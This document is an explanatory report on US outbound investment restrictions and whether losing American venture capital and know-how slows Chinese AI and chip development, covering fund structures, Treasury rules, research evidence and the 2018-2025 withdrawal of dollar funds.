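# Whether cutting off US capital and know-how slows Chinese AI development

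## What US investors provide and how to tell whether losing it matters

Outbound investment restrictions limit where a country's citizens and companies may invest abroad. The United States has applied them to investment in Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) and chip companies since January 2025. In October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed extending them to ban American investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. Supporters of these rules argue that American investors bring expertise, contacts and prestige as well as money, and that Chinese companies would advance more slowly without them. Critics reply that Chinese state funds, technology companies and stock markets can supply the money, and that Chinese AI developers are short of advanced chips rather than money.

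Most of the argument concerns venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in return for shares. The investors usually also give advice, and sometimes they sit on the board. Their knowledge and contacts may matter a good deal to a start-up with no revenue, because it depends on a handful of backers, while a large listed company can borrow or sell shares to anyone.

### How a venture fund works

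Limited partners put money into a venture fund, but its managers, called general partners, choose the investments. The start-ups that receive the money are the fund's portfolio companies. The fund gets shares in return, and it profits only if it can later sell them for more, typically after a start-up lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. Many start-ups fail, so a fund relies on a few big successes. The managers usually keep part of the profit, which gives them a strong reason to help promising companies.

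*The CCP's Investors* (2024), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), is the fullest public account of American funds in China. It examines five American firms with large Chinese portfolios: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International. Their limited partners included university endowments, pension funds, companies, wealthy individuals and family offices, which each manage one rich family's money.

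An endowment that invests in a venture fund has no say in which start-ups the fund backs and seldom deals with them. The fund's managers are the ones who advise the start-ups. American money can therefore reach a Chinese company without American know-how, as when a Chinese manager invests an American pension fund's dollars. Know-how can also arrive without the money, if an American manager invests a Chinese insurer's yuan.

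Investors in China distinguish between dollar funds, which raise US dollars mostly from foreign institutions, and yuan funds, which raise Chinese currency mostly from Chinese companies, individuals and governments. American firms have run both, and they set up some of their yuan funds to enter industries where China restricts foreign investment. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the two kinds were "deeply intertwined in practice" and often shared managers, networks and a brand name. At GGV, for instance, several partners worked on both. Some yuan funds also took money from American limited partners, though Sequoia told the committee that its Chinese arm's yuan funds had none.

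This overlap affects how to interpret the committee's best-known figure, that the five firms invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies with ties to the military, to human rights abuses or to the state's plans for the chip industry. The total mixes dollar and yuan investments, so part of it was probably Chinese money under American management, which makes it too high as a measure of how much American capital China stood to lose. But it also leaves out every other American investor, and in that respect it is much too low.

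### Intangible benefits

Intangible benefits, a term that appears in the American rules, are what an investor gives a company besides money: management advice, contacts, help with hiring, and the credibility of its name. Technology founders are often specialists who have never run a business, while a venture firm sees dozens of companies at once and can apply lessons from one to another. Walden told the committee that companies with no revenue yet often expect advice on growth from their investors, whereas late-stage funds look mainly at past financial results. If that is right, intangible benefits matter most in early investments, when the sums are smallest.

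The help is often mundane. GGV ran a finance training programme with Tsinghua University for companies in its circle, and had a team that helped with recruiting and marketing. One of its partners told the committee that the job involved being "a part time therapist" to founders facing decisions such as lay-offs. The committee gave particular weight to help with expansion abroad, where an American firm can make introductions that a Chinese one cannot. This is business help, and it does not teach anyone to build a better chip or train a better model. Technical know-how is the practical knowledge of how to build a technology, which passes more through people than through documents. The claim that American investors provide it is stronger, and needs separate evidence from the companies they backed between 2001 and 2021.

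Unlike advice, credibility works by influencing other investors. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Ngor Luong (2024), an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described an investment by the chipmaker Intel's venture arm in a Chinese AI chip company called Easy Tech. The deal raised the company's profile, and a state-backed investor from the city of Zhuhai then invested too. In Luong's account, the American stake signaled the company's quality to a Chinese government fund. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the Zhuhai investor might have invested anyway. But it gives some reason to doubt that Chinese state money would simply replace American money that leaves.

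### The claim for restriction and the claim against

Supporters of restriction argue that when an American fund invests in a Chinese AI or chip company, the company gets money, along with advice and standing it could not easily get elsewhere, so it grows faster and builds better technology. The technology has military as well as civilian uses, and the Chinese government can draw on private companies for its army and surveillance system. They conclude that American investment helps China reach a given capability sooner, and that stopping the investment would delay it.

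The House Select Committee on the CCP makes the fullest case for this view. It called American investment critical to the early growth of some of China's largest AI and chip companies, and judged the intangible benefits as important as the funding. It also saw a contradiction in US policy, which barred exports of sensitive technology to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but left Americans free to finance the next SMIC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a shorter version of the argument in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), the release announcing the October 2026 proposal, saying the aim was to keep American money from helping rival states build "critical technologies that threaten U.S. national security". Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, emphasizes the money itself. "Capital can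 accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can", Singleton told the Associated Press in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), a story carried by ABC News.

The committee documented that Chinese companies received American money and help. It did so by tracing the investments of five firms, which cannot establish how the same companies would have fared with only Chinese backers. The committee also objected to American retirement savings paying for surveillance and forced labour, and someone who shares that objection can favour a ban even if it does not slow Chinese AI development.

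The opposing argument is that losing an American investor hardly changes a Chinese company's budget or progress. Other investors, Chinese or foreign, take up the stake because they want the returns. If they do not, and the company matters to Beijing, the Chinese government pays. Zachary Arnold, then also at CSET, made this argument in his March 2021 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. He said that American capital was "not currently a limiting factor in China's technology industry" and that Chinese technology firms depended more on other foreign inputs, such as expertise.

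Arnold's numbers support the first half of that sentence, with some limits. Companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong had made more than 5,000 corporate venture investments in China since 2016, while American companies had made 256, under 5% of the total. These figures count deals rather than dollars and cover only the venture arms of large companies, so they leave out firms like Sequoia. Arnold also looked at five prominent technology companies listed in mainland China and found that no foreign shareholder owned as much as 1% of any of them. The prediction that others would quickly fill the gap was about companies of this kind. Arnold was more careful about a wider ban that included privately held start-ups, and said only that it might not meaningfully limit their access to capital.

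The testimony is also old for this subject. Arnold said the most advanced AI models cost millions of dollars to train, a sum that many investors could cover. He spoke more than a year before the United States imposed broad controls on exports of AI chips to China, and the argument that chips are the scarcer input became prominent only later. In February 2024 Luong told the same commission that access to advanced chips was critical for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and that Chinese developers seemed to use chips from the American company Nvidia more often than Chinese ones. Luong added that the export controls would probably hold back Chinese AI, at least in the short term.

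The committee and Arnold agree that expertise matters but disagree about how much of it comes with investment. Arnold expected investment restrictions to be useful mainly where they also blocked talent and expertise that came with the money. The example was chip manufacturing, where Chinese firms were still hiring experienced engineers and managers from Taiwan and elsewhere. In AI, Arnold thought China was already growing less reliant on foreign expertise, although it still gained a great deal from Chinese-born researchers who returned after studying or working in the United States. An investment ban does not stop engineers from changing jobs or graduates from going home, so Arnold preferred policies aimed directly at talent, including more research funding and easier immigration to the United States.

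### What the US rules forbid

President Biden signed the first order on outbound investment in August 2023. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the order covered chips, quantum computing and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and cited the intangible benefits that often accompany American investment as part of the threat. Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They ban some deals and require Americans to notify Treasury of others. For AI, the line between the two depends on the system's intended use and how much computing went into training it. Treasury does not review deals case by case, so investors must determine which category applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The rules also restrict American institutions from investing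 as limited partners in a foreign fund that they know will probably invest in the covered Chinese companies, unless the sum is $2 million or less or the fund gives certain contractual assurances. Americans who work for a foreign fund may not knowingly direct it into a deal that the rules would forbid them to make themselves.

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which added countries such as Russia and Iran and sectors such as supercomputing. Treasury's proposal of 22 October 2026 to carry out the act would ban American investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system (a "super intelligence system" in the proposal's wording). The law firm WilmerHale, in *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), calls this significantly more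 restrictive than the present mix of bans and notifications. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, explains that Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because the technology is moving too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The new definition covers agent software, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Companies would also find it harder to escape the ban by moving their headquarters abroad, because it would depend on where they do most of their business. Deals of $50,000 or less would be exempt. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

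Both the current rules and the proposal largely exempt publicly traded shares. An American may buy shares in a Chinese AI company on a stock exchange in any country, as long as the purchase brings no rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*, by the law firm McDermott, sets out this condition. Separate sanctions forbid Americans to buy shares in certain companies, including SMIC. The exemption follows from Treasury's stated aim, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, was to restrict investments likely to convey both money and intangible benefits. Someone who buys a few thousand shares through a broker does not advise the company, help it find engineers or sit on its board.

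Such a buyer often gives the company no money, because the payment goes to whoever sold the shares. The company does receive money when it issues new shares after listing, in what is called a follow-on offering. Treasury confirmed in December 2025 that the exception also covers these offerings, as Mondaq reported in *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule*. A Chinese AI company that has lost its American venture investors can therefore list its shares and later raise American money again, but without the advice venture investors provide. The exception makes sense for a policy aimed at know-how, but it fits poorly with Singleton's argument that capital itself speeds up military technology.

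### A test for whether the loss matters

The two claims disagree about quantities, and writing those quantities down makes the disagreement easier to examine. When American investors leave, the progress that a company or a sector loses is roughly

lost progress ≈ s × (1 − r) × e + k

Here s is the American share of its funding. The replacement rate, r, is the share of the lost American investment that other investors make up, so s(1 − r) is the fraction of total funding that is lost and not replaced. The response of progress to money, e, is the percentage by which progress slows for each 1% fall in funding. The last term, k, is the slowdown from losing know-how and other intangible benefits, regardless of how much of the money is replaced.

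Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese AI company gets 15% of its funding from American investors, that other investors replace 80% of that money, and that e is 0.5. The company loses 15% × 20%, or 3%, of its funding. Its progress slows by half of that, 1.5%, not counting k, so work that would have taken a year takes five or six days longer. With no replacement the slowdown would be 7.5%, and with full replacement it would be zero. A k of only 3% would slow progress twice as much as the loss of money in the original example, which is why the argument about intangible benefits matters so much to supporters of restriction.

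In these terms, Arnold's position is that s is small and r is close to 1, so the first term nearly vanishes and only k is left. The House committee's position is that k is large. The argument about chips concerns e. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits progress, so more of any other input helps little. Suppose a developer has enough money for 10,000 advanced chips but can obtain only 6,000 because export controls limit the supply. If it loses 3% of its budget, it can still pay for 9,700, so it still gets 6,000 and its models improve at the same pace as before. Here e is close to zero, and it makes little difference how much American money left or who replaced it.

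Even during a chip shortage, e would rarely be exactly zero, because companies also use money to pay salaries, rent computing power in other countries and outbid rivals for the chips on sale. Chip makers can also use it to help relieve the shortage. Arnold put the cost of a chip factory at tens of billions of dollars, and that of a single high-end lithography machine, which draws the circuits, at about $170 million. The same shortage can therefore lower e for companies that train AI models and keep it high for companies trying to supply them with chips. A shortage also affects which kinds of know-how are valuable. Marketing advice does little for a developer waiting for chips, while an engineer who can get more out of each chip, or more working chips out of a factory, becomes more valuable.

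The formula treats its terms as separate, but in practice they affect each other. If an American name attracts Chinese investors, as in Luong's example of Easy Tech, then losing the name lowers r, the replacement rate, and part of the harm from lost credibility shows up as lost funding. The replacement rate can also exceed 1. Luong noted that American restrictions add to the pressure on Beijing to pursue self-sufficiency, and if Beijing responds by spending more than the Americans withdrew, the sector ends up with more money than before. Timing also matters, because American investors may provide a small share of everything a company ever raises but most of its first round. A start-up that cannot raise a first round closes or never opens, rather than slowing down by 1.5%. The formula is therefore more reliable for a whole sector, where such failures average out, than for a single young company.

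Estimates of s and r can start from funding records. Outsiders can only infer e, for instance from whether a company's managers complain of a lack of money or a lack of chips. The hardest term to estimate is k. Arnold's testimony lists what officials would need to know before restricting a deal, and several items help check any claim that k is large. They include whether the American investor has expertise that others lack, whether the investor is likely to share it with the company, and whether the company could get the same thing some other way. In 2021 Arnold knew of no office, inside or outside government, that could answer such questions comprehensively. The U.S. Department of the Treasury has since begun to collect some of the relevant information. In the programme's first 21 months, it received about 100 notifications of investments in Chinese chip and AI companies.

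## American venture capital in Chinese chips and AI, 2001 to 2021

Walden International is the best example of an American investor that gave Chinese technology companies more than money. The California firm backed the chipmaker SMIC and the equipment maker AMEC when both were young, and its founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on both boards. Records of these investments show what kind of help Walden gave and, less clearly, how much difference it made.

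### Walden, SMIC and AMEC

Walden first invested in SMIC in 2001, about a year after the chipmaker's founding, and put in roughly $52 million in all. Tan joined SMIC's board the same year and stayed until 2018. For part of that time he also ran Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, so SMIC had a director with direct experience of the American chip industry.

In an early memo obtained by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Walden wrote that China had few experienced managers and was weak in chip design, and that SMIC would have to train its own team. Walden expected the country to overcome these problems because Chinese engineers were coming home from abroad. It also saw the government's support for the industry as an advantage for SMIC. SMIC has since received billions of dollars from the Chinese state, far more than Walden's $52 million. But Walden's money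 arrived in the company's second year, when SMIC may have had fewer other sources of funding. The committee does not show that SMIC would have been short of money without it.

AMEC makes etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon. Walden invested about $38 million in it between 2005 and 2019, in dollars and yuan, and Tan and another Walden manager, Hing Wong, held board seats. According to a Walden document, AMEC's chief executive had never held such a job before. In an essay marking AMEC's 2019 stock market listing, Tan wrote that he had advised the company on strategy, business planning and team building, brought in shareholders and partners, and helped it develop customers.

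Help winning customers is valuable to a new toolmaker, which has to persuade chipmakers to risk their production lines on an unproven machine. SMIC became one of AMEC's customers, and Tan was a director of both, though the committee does not say that he arranged any sale. Walden also backed GalaxyCore, an image sensor designer with no factory of its own, which became SMIC's largest local customer in 2008. Joining Walden's portfolio gave a Chinese start-up access to suppliers and buyers it would otherwise have had to find itself.

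AMEC's technical know-how came from its founder, Gerald Yin, who knew etching technology before Walden invested. He had spent much of his career at Applied Materials and Lam Research, two American companies that specialize in it. American chip companies have sued AMEC, alleging that it misappropriated trade secrets and infringed patents. One Chinese-language description of Walden says that the firm "assists in technology transfer", but the committee quotes the phrase without giving an example.

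Walden also worked with Chinese public money. In 2011 it joined Chinese government entities to create what Chinese media called the country's first fund devoted to chips, and in 2017 it set up a $500 million chip fund with China Everbright, a state-owned asset manager. To the extent that the money in these funds was Chinese, Walden provided China with an experienced manager rather than capital.

### The House committee's four channels

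The committee lists four kinds of help that American investors gave: support for expansion abroad, management advice, help finding talent, and credibility with other investors and business partners. Tan's account of his work for AMEC covers parts of the last three. The best examples of support for expansion abroad come from GGV and Sequoia.

GGV listed introductions for Chinese internet companies "looking to the US" among its 2014 achievements. One company in its portfolio said GGV's American partners took Chinese start-ups to Silicon Valley and connected them with people there. Sequoia went further for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It and its Chinese arm had invested more than $1.4 billion in the company from 2014 onwards, and when the US government investigated TikTok as a security risk in 2020, the Sequoia partner Doug Leone reportedly pressed officials to find a way to keep the app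 running in the United States. A Chinese state fund could not have done this, and would probably have hurt ByteDance's case by trying. Access to American users was very valuable to ByteDance, and the revenue could help pay for AI research, but Leone's lobbying did not improve its engineers' AI skills.

The evidence for management advice is weaker than it first appears. GGV's finance training with Tsinghua University, one of the committee's main examples, appears from the university announcements the committee cites to have begun only in September 2021, too late to explain how Chinese companies grew over the previous two decades. On talent, staff from GGV, GSR, Walden and Sequoia's Chinese arm took part in a start-up competition connected to the Thousand Talents Plan, a government programme for recruiting experts from abroad. There, American investors contributed their judgement to a Chinese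 state effort that already existed.

To support its point about credibility, the committee relies on a working paper later published as *Responding to uncertainty* (Huang, Kenney and Patton, 2015), which examines how foreign venture firms in China choose their co-investors. The committee quotes the working paper's statement that Chinese companies with foreign venture backing are more likely to list abroad and to have prestigious lawyers, bankers and accountants. This correlation may arise because companies planning to list abroad attract both foreign investors and good lawyers.

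Much of the committee's evidence about the quality of the help comes from the investors themselves. Tan was celebrating a company he had backed, and GGV was advertising. Venture firms compete for promising start-ups and for limited partners' money, so they have reason to exaggerate what they offer. When Walden and GGV answered the committee's questions, though, they were under investigation and had reason to make their help sound ordinary. Walden still said that it often helped its companies identify talent, meet other investors and plan strategy, so the help was probably real. Its effect is harder to judge, because the committee's account of these benefits does not include a product that a company finished sooner because of an American investor, or a customer it would have lost without one.

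### How much of the AI money was American

The committee's examples cannot show how common American investors were. CSET published a broader count in February 2023, based on Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding. Between 2015 and 2021, American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals in Chinese AI companies, or 17%. Those deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

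The 37% is the largest share of all AI funding that these American investors could have contributed. CSET did not know what each participant paid, so it counted the full value of every deal that at least one American joined. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round and Chinese investors supplied the rest, the $40.2 billion total includes all $100 million. If Americans supplied half of the money in the deals they joined, their share would be 18%, and if they supplied a fifth, it would be 7%. The 15% American share in the earlier example would mean that they supplied about two-fifths.

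The ceiling covers only investors that the database identifies as American, so it may miss American money that Chinese fund managers invested. That omission affects estimates of the money China stood to lose more than estimates of the know-how.

Most deals had no American participant, and in 92% of those every investor was Chinese, so about three-quarters of all deals were purely Chinese. Deals with American investors were larger, averaging $100 million compared with $37 million for the rest. American investors may have helped companies raise more, or they may have preferred companies that could already raise a lot. We can't tell which from CSET's totals.

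The number and timing of the deals matter more than the dollars for judging the effect of advice. CSET found that 91% of the American deals came at venture stages, including seed and angel rounds, which are usually the first outside money a company takes. Like Walden, CSET associates intangible benefits with investments this early. A founder at that stage is still choosing a first product and first managers, and a good suggestion can change either choice.

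Two investments that the House Select Committee on the CCP examined show how an investor's influence can depend on when it invests. Sequoia's Chinese arm invested in DeepGlint, an image-recognition company, in 2014, a year after its founding, when an investor could have shaped it in many ways. GGV invested in Megvii, a facial-recognition company, in February 2019, around the time American banks were preparing its stock market listing. Megvii had made most of its important choices by then. Even an early investor may stay passive, however. In most deals with several investors, one takes the lead and does most of the advising, and CSET's headline figures do not show how often the lead investor was American.

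### Picking good companies or improving them

A company's success after an American fund invests may have little to do with the fund. Venture investors look for companies that are likely to succeed, and many of these would have succeeded with another backer. To measure what an investor adds, researchers need something that changes how much help a company gets without changing which companies get it.

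*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, uses new airline routes to study how monitoring by investors affects start-ups. A faster route between their cities makes it easier for an investor to visit a start-up that it chose before the route existed. For example, Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City, had an investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The quickest journey between them went through Chicago until 1988, when Delta introduced a direct flight from Boston. The researchers compared changes in companies like Anesta after a new route with changes in other companies over the same period. They also controlled for local booms, since a thriving city might gain both new flights and more inventive companies.

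The study covered 22,986 American start-ups and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. In 1,131 cases, a new airline route cut the round trip between a company and its investor by an average of 126 minutes. The companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations, a common measure of a patent's importance. A company's chance of going public in a given year rose by about one percentage point. Most of these effects appeared between one and two years after the route opened and came mainly from shorter trips for lead investors. In a separate survey of 306 venture investors, 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at their companies.

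This is good evidence that involved investors make companies more innovative, and therefore that k, the know-how term in the earlier formula, is greater than zero. It does not show how large k is. The researchers measured the effect of seeing somewhat more of an existing investor, and losing that investor altogether could matter far more. The start-ups were also all American, with access to the world's largest pool of experienced managers. Advice might help more in a country where experienced managers were scarce, as they were in China when Walden invested in SMIC.

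The study also suggests that advice works better in person. To deal with the distance, American firms built teams in China. In 2014 a GGV managing partner said the firm was "considered a local firm" there, and about half of its partners reportedly worked in the country. Much of the advice that Chinese companies received from American firms probably came from people who lived in China and could keep giving it under another firm's name.

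Guo and Jiang's *Venture Capital Investment and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Firms* compared foreign and domestic investors in China. It matched 258 manufacturers with venture backing between 1998 and 2007 to companies that had none but were in the same industry and place and were about equally profitable. Foreign and Chinese investors both chose companies that were already doing better than others. Labour productivity improved after both kinds of investment, but only the companies with foreign investors also became significantly more profitable and spent a larger share of their sales on research and development.

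Guo and Jiang attribute the difference to experience and incentives. Most Chinese venture firms at the time were offshoots of local governments, large companies or universities. Former officials or managers of state companies often ran them, for a fixed salary and a bonus. Foreign firms had been in the business longer and tied their managers' pay closely to results. Most foreign firms were limited partnerships, a legal form that suits this kind of profit-sharing and China did not permit until June 2007. If this explanation is right, the foreign advantage should have shrunk as Chinese firms gained experience and adopted the same structure.

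Guo and Jiang acknowledge that their matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. An ambitious founder might seek out a foreign investor and also spend more on research, without the investment causing the spending. They checked for such hidden differences using the number of stock market listings in each company's city, but they report this check only for venture-backed companies as a group, not for foreign and domestic investors separately. The study supports the claim that foreign investors added something that Chinese investors of the time did not, but because those foreign investors came from many countries, it does not show how much of this was specifically American.

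Some foreign advantage seems to have lasted into the next decade. Bertoni et al. (2022), in *The Benefit of Cross-Border Investments in the Chinese Emerging Venture Capital*, examined 22,602 venture capital and private equity investments in 14,618 Chinese companies between 2007 and 2016. Foreign investments were significantly more likely to end in a successful exit, such as a stock market listing. Humphery-Jenner and Suchard (2013), in *Foreign venture capitalists and the internationalization of entrepreneurial companies*, found a likely reason. After taking steps to account for selection, they found that foreign investors made Chinese companies more likely to list on a foreign exchange, and to use a top lawyer, banker or accountant when they did.

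These two studies support the committee's claims about expansion abroad and credibility. A listing matters to a company's progress because it raises money that can pay for research. But an exit measures how well investors get their money out, and a company with mediocre technology can still list in New York if it has good lawyers and growing sales.

### Business advice and technical know-how

Almost all of this evidence is about business help. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) requires engineers who know how to select and clean enormous amounts of data, how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and which results from small experiments will hold up in a large one. An investor can be excellent at helping a start-up hire its first finance chief without knowing any of this. The patents in the airline study come closest to a technical outcome,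 but better management alone can lead a company to patent more.

Economists have found that technical knowledge crosses borders through venture deals, mostly from the start-up to the investor. In *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025) review research on foreign investment in American start-ups, including a study of foreign companies that bought stakes in them between 1976 and 2015. After these deals, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country as the investor learned from the start-up. The increase was greater if that country had lagged behind, and it was particularly large for Chinese investors. When an American fund invests in a Chinese start-up, the same process would carry knowledge to the United States.

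A paper by Qiu gives some support to that idea. It finds that after foreign companies received their first American venture investment, American firms' patents increased in number and quality, particularly in technologies related to those of the foreign companies. The United States may therefore lose some knowledge too if it ends American investment in China.

Paine and colleagues add that knowledge can also flow from the investor to the start-up when the investor is more technologically advanced. They expect this especially of corporate venture arms, whose parent companies make products. By that reasoning, Qualcomm Ventures, which belongs to the American chip company Qualcomm, was a more likely source of technical know-how than Sequoia. Qualcomm Ventures staff supported an investment in SJSemi, a joint venture of SMIC, in 2015. The following year, SMIC, SJSemi and Qualcomm announced mass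 production using an advanced technique for putting electrical contacts on finished chips. This is about the closest the House Select Committee on the CCP comes to showing technical help from an investor. But a large customer often works with its suppliers' engineers whether or not it owns shares in them, and the committee does not say what, if anything, SJSemi learned because of the investment.

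The most specific claim about AI comes from Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money*, published after President Biden's order of August 2023, Fist said that venture firms had hired advisers from places like OpenAI and DeepMind. Such an adviser might talk to a start-up's staff over several months and send them "thoughts and documents", leading them towards a particular approach to a technical problem without anyone having to reveal secrets. This could greatly help a company training large models, since knowing which approaches have failed elsewhere saves time and chips. However, Fist was describing American venture firms in general, and the article names no Chinese start-up that received such advice.

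American venture investments from 2001 to 2021 also provide little direct evidence about whether American investors could help a Chinese company build a frontier language model. The firms mostly backed Chinese AI companies that worked on things like facial recognition and video apps, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. One of the few generative AI investments the committee describes is $2.2 million from Sequoia's Chinese arm for Surreal, a start-up that made deepfake videos and has since moved to Los Angeles and renamed itself HeyGen.

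Business help becomes less valuable as an industry matures. Gary Rieschel, the founding managing partner of the Shanghai venture firm Qiming, told The China Project that when Qiming began investing in 2006, it was hard to find even one experienced chief executive in China. By 2023, he said, a start-up could usually recruit a complete team. Rieschel had an interest in saying so because his firm competes with American investors, but his account fits Guo and Jiang's explanation of the foreign advantage. American investors probably helped most when SMIC and AMEC were founded, and less by the time American venture investment in China began to fall after 2018.

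Losing these investors could still harm Chinese companies. Paine and colleagues report that after the United States tightened its screening of foreign investors in 2018, Chinese venture firms backed about 39% fewer American start-ups in the affected industries than in comparable ones. Chinese firms had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds there, so if no one had replaced them, the number of start-ups receiving money should have fallen by roughly 4%, but it fell by 10%. American firms that used to invest alongside the Chinese ones had also cut back, partly because they had relied on their Chinese partners for access to China's market. In the terms of the earlier formula, the replacement rate was below zero, even in the world's largest venture capital market. Chinese start-ups that lost American co-investors faced the same danger, although their government was willing to step in with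 public money.

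## The withdrawal of dollar funds from China, 2018 to 2025

American venture investment in China fell by about nine-tenths, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.27 billion in 2022, according to Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* (2023). This drop came before the outbound investment order of August 2023 and the rules that followed in 2025. The withdrawal is a kind of natural experiment. Chinese start-ups lost most of their American investors, so their later funding gives some idea of how much those investors mattered. But the experiment is imperfect because the investors had several reasons to leave, some of which also hurt the start-ups directly.

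### When the money left

A few very large funding rounds raised Rhodium's total for 2018, which makes the fall look steeper and earlier than it was. *Examining US Investments in China* (Navas and Gao, 2023) used records from the data company PitchBook to count venture deals in mainland China that included a US investor. It treated the Chinese arms of American firms, such as Sequoia's, as American.

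| Year | Deals with a US investor | Full value of those deals | AI deals among them | Chip deals among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 814 | $48.5 billion | 166 | 17 |
| 2019 | 541 | $30.0 billion | 124 | 18 |
| 2020 | 671 | $35.6 billion | 140 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,081 | $45.4 billion | 252 | 79 |
| 2022 | 595 | $14.5 billion | 139 | 72 |
| 2023, to 12 July | 153 | $3.2 billion | 29 | 17 |

Like CSET's total for AI companies, these values include other investors' money in the same deals, which is probably why they are so much higher than Rhodium's. A single $14 billion round for the payments company Ant Group makes up more than a quarter of the 2018 figure. Without it, 2021 would be the peak by value as well as by number. American investors joined more Chinese deals in 2021 than in any other year since at least 2015, and did not retreat sharply until 2022.

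Fundraising held up longer than dealmaking. Dollar venture funds for China raised $17.2 billion in 2022 and less than $6 billion over the next three years, ION Analytics reports. American limited partners had already become choosier. Navas and Gao counted 31 American commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2022, compared with 107 in 2018. But Sequoia's Chinese arm still raised $9 billion that year. Dollar funds had plenty of money in the year when the number of deals with American investors nearly halved, so the fall was due to managers' reluctance to invest rather than a shortage of dollars.

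Washington may have influenced them before it passed any rule. In 2021 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the administration was looking at American investment that could get around the spirit of export controls. Two senators circulated a bill on outbound investment the same year, as Bauerle Danzman (2024) recounts in *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Venture investors tie up their money for years, so they have good reason to act on a restriction they expect. Still, the 2025 rules cannot have caused most of the fall. By 2023, according to Bauerle Danzman, American investment in Chinese companies was already down to 30% of its 2021 level. (Her figure includes takeovers but leaves out new factories.)

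### The break-up of Sequoia and GGV

In June 2023 Sequoia announced that it would split into three independent firms by the end of March 2024. Its Chinese arm became HongShan in English and kept its old name in Chinese. The South China Morning Post's *Sequoia Capital splits into 3 firms, separating China operations from the US* reports that Sequoia's regional heads gave business reasons in a letter to limited partners. They wrote that the shared brand confused people, that the arms' portfolios conflicted, and that the central back office had become a hindrance. A Chinese private equity executive said more bluntly in TMTPost's *Venture Capital Giant Sequoia to Split into Three Entities* (2023) that an American brand used to be worth a premium in China and had become a risk.

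The separation ended profit sharing and common back-office services (Fortune, 2023), but much stayed the same. Neil Shen, who had run the Chinese arm since 2005, remained in charge, and his team had already been raising its own money and choosing its own investments. The California state pension fund CalPERS and the Canada Pension Plan were still investors in HongShan's dollar fund in 2024, according to the Financial Times' *Sequoia Capital’s former China unit raises new $2.5bn start-up fund*. In March that year HongShan also finished raising a yuan fund of 18 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), with money from the Hangzhou city government and from insurers. HongShan invested that year in Zhipu and Moonshot, two of the leading Chinese developers of large language models. Overlapping teams manage the two funds, so a founder who took yuan from HongShan could get advice from people who had learned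 the business at Sequoia.

GGV was under more direct pressure. CSET had identified it as the most prolific American investor in Chinese AI start-ups, and AVCJ reported that 43 of the 112 AI investments GGV made worldwide between 2015 and 2021 were in China. The House committee opened its investigation in the summer of 2023, and GGV announced its own split that September. The American half became Notable Capital. The Asian half became Granite Asia, which Jenny Lee and Jixun Foo run from Singapore (The Star, *GGV Asia eyes expansion into private credit after split with US*, 2024). GGV's yuan funds continued in China as Jiyuan Capital, led by Eric Xu. The older funds also kept operating and could still invest their remaining money in new companies, according to Bloomberg (2024).

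In both cases, Chinese founders' advisers mostly kept their jobs, but the founders lost easy access to the advisers' American colleagues, who could make introductions in Silicon Valley or lobby in Washington, as Doug Leone did for ByteDance. The founders may also have lost some of their advisers' attention. HongShan struggled to invest its $9 billion, which annoyed its limited partners, and it began looking for deals in Europe and North Asia because of "shrinking options" in China, according to *HongShan, spun out of Sequoia last year, is reportedly struggling to invest* (2024). Granite Asia moved into lending and by August 2026 had raised more than $500 million for loans to companies across Asia (Didymus, 2026, *Granite Asia tops $500m for first private credit strategy*). Loans suit companies with steady revenue, which young AI developers rarely have.

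### How far start-up funding fell

Foreign investors supplied roughly half of Chinese start-up funding in 2018 and just over a tenth in the first eight months of 2025, according to Shanghai DZH data cited in KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*. Total funding also fell, so the foreign share did not shrink simply because Chinese investors were putting in more.

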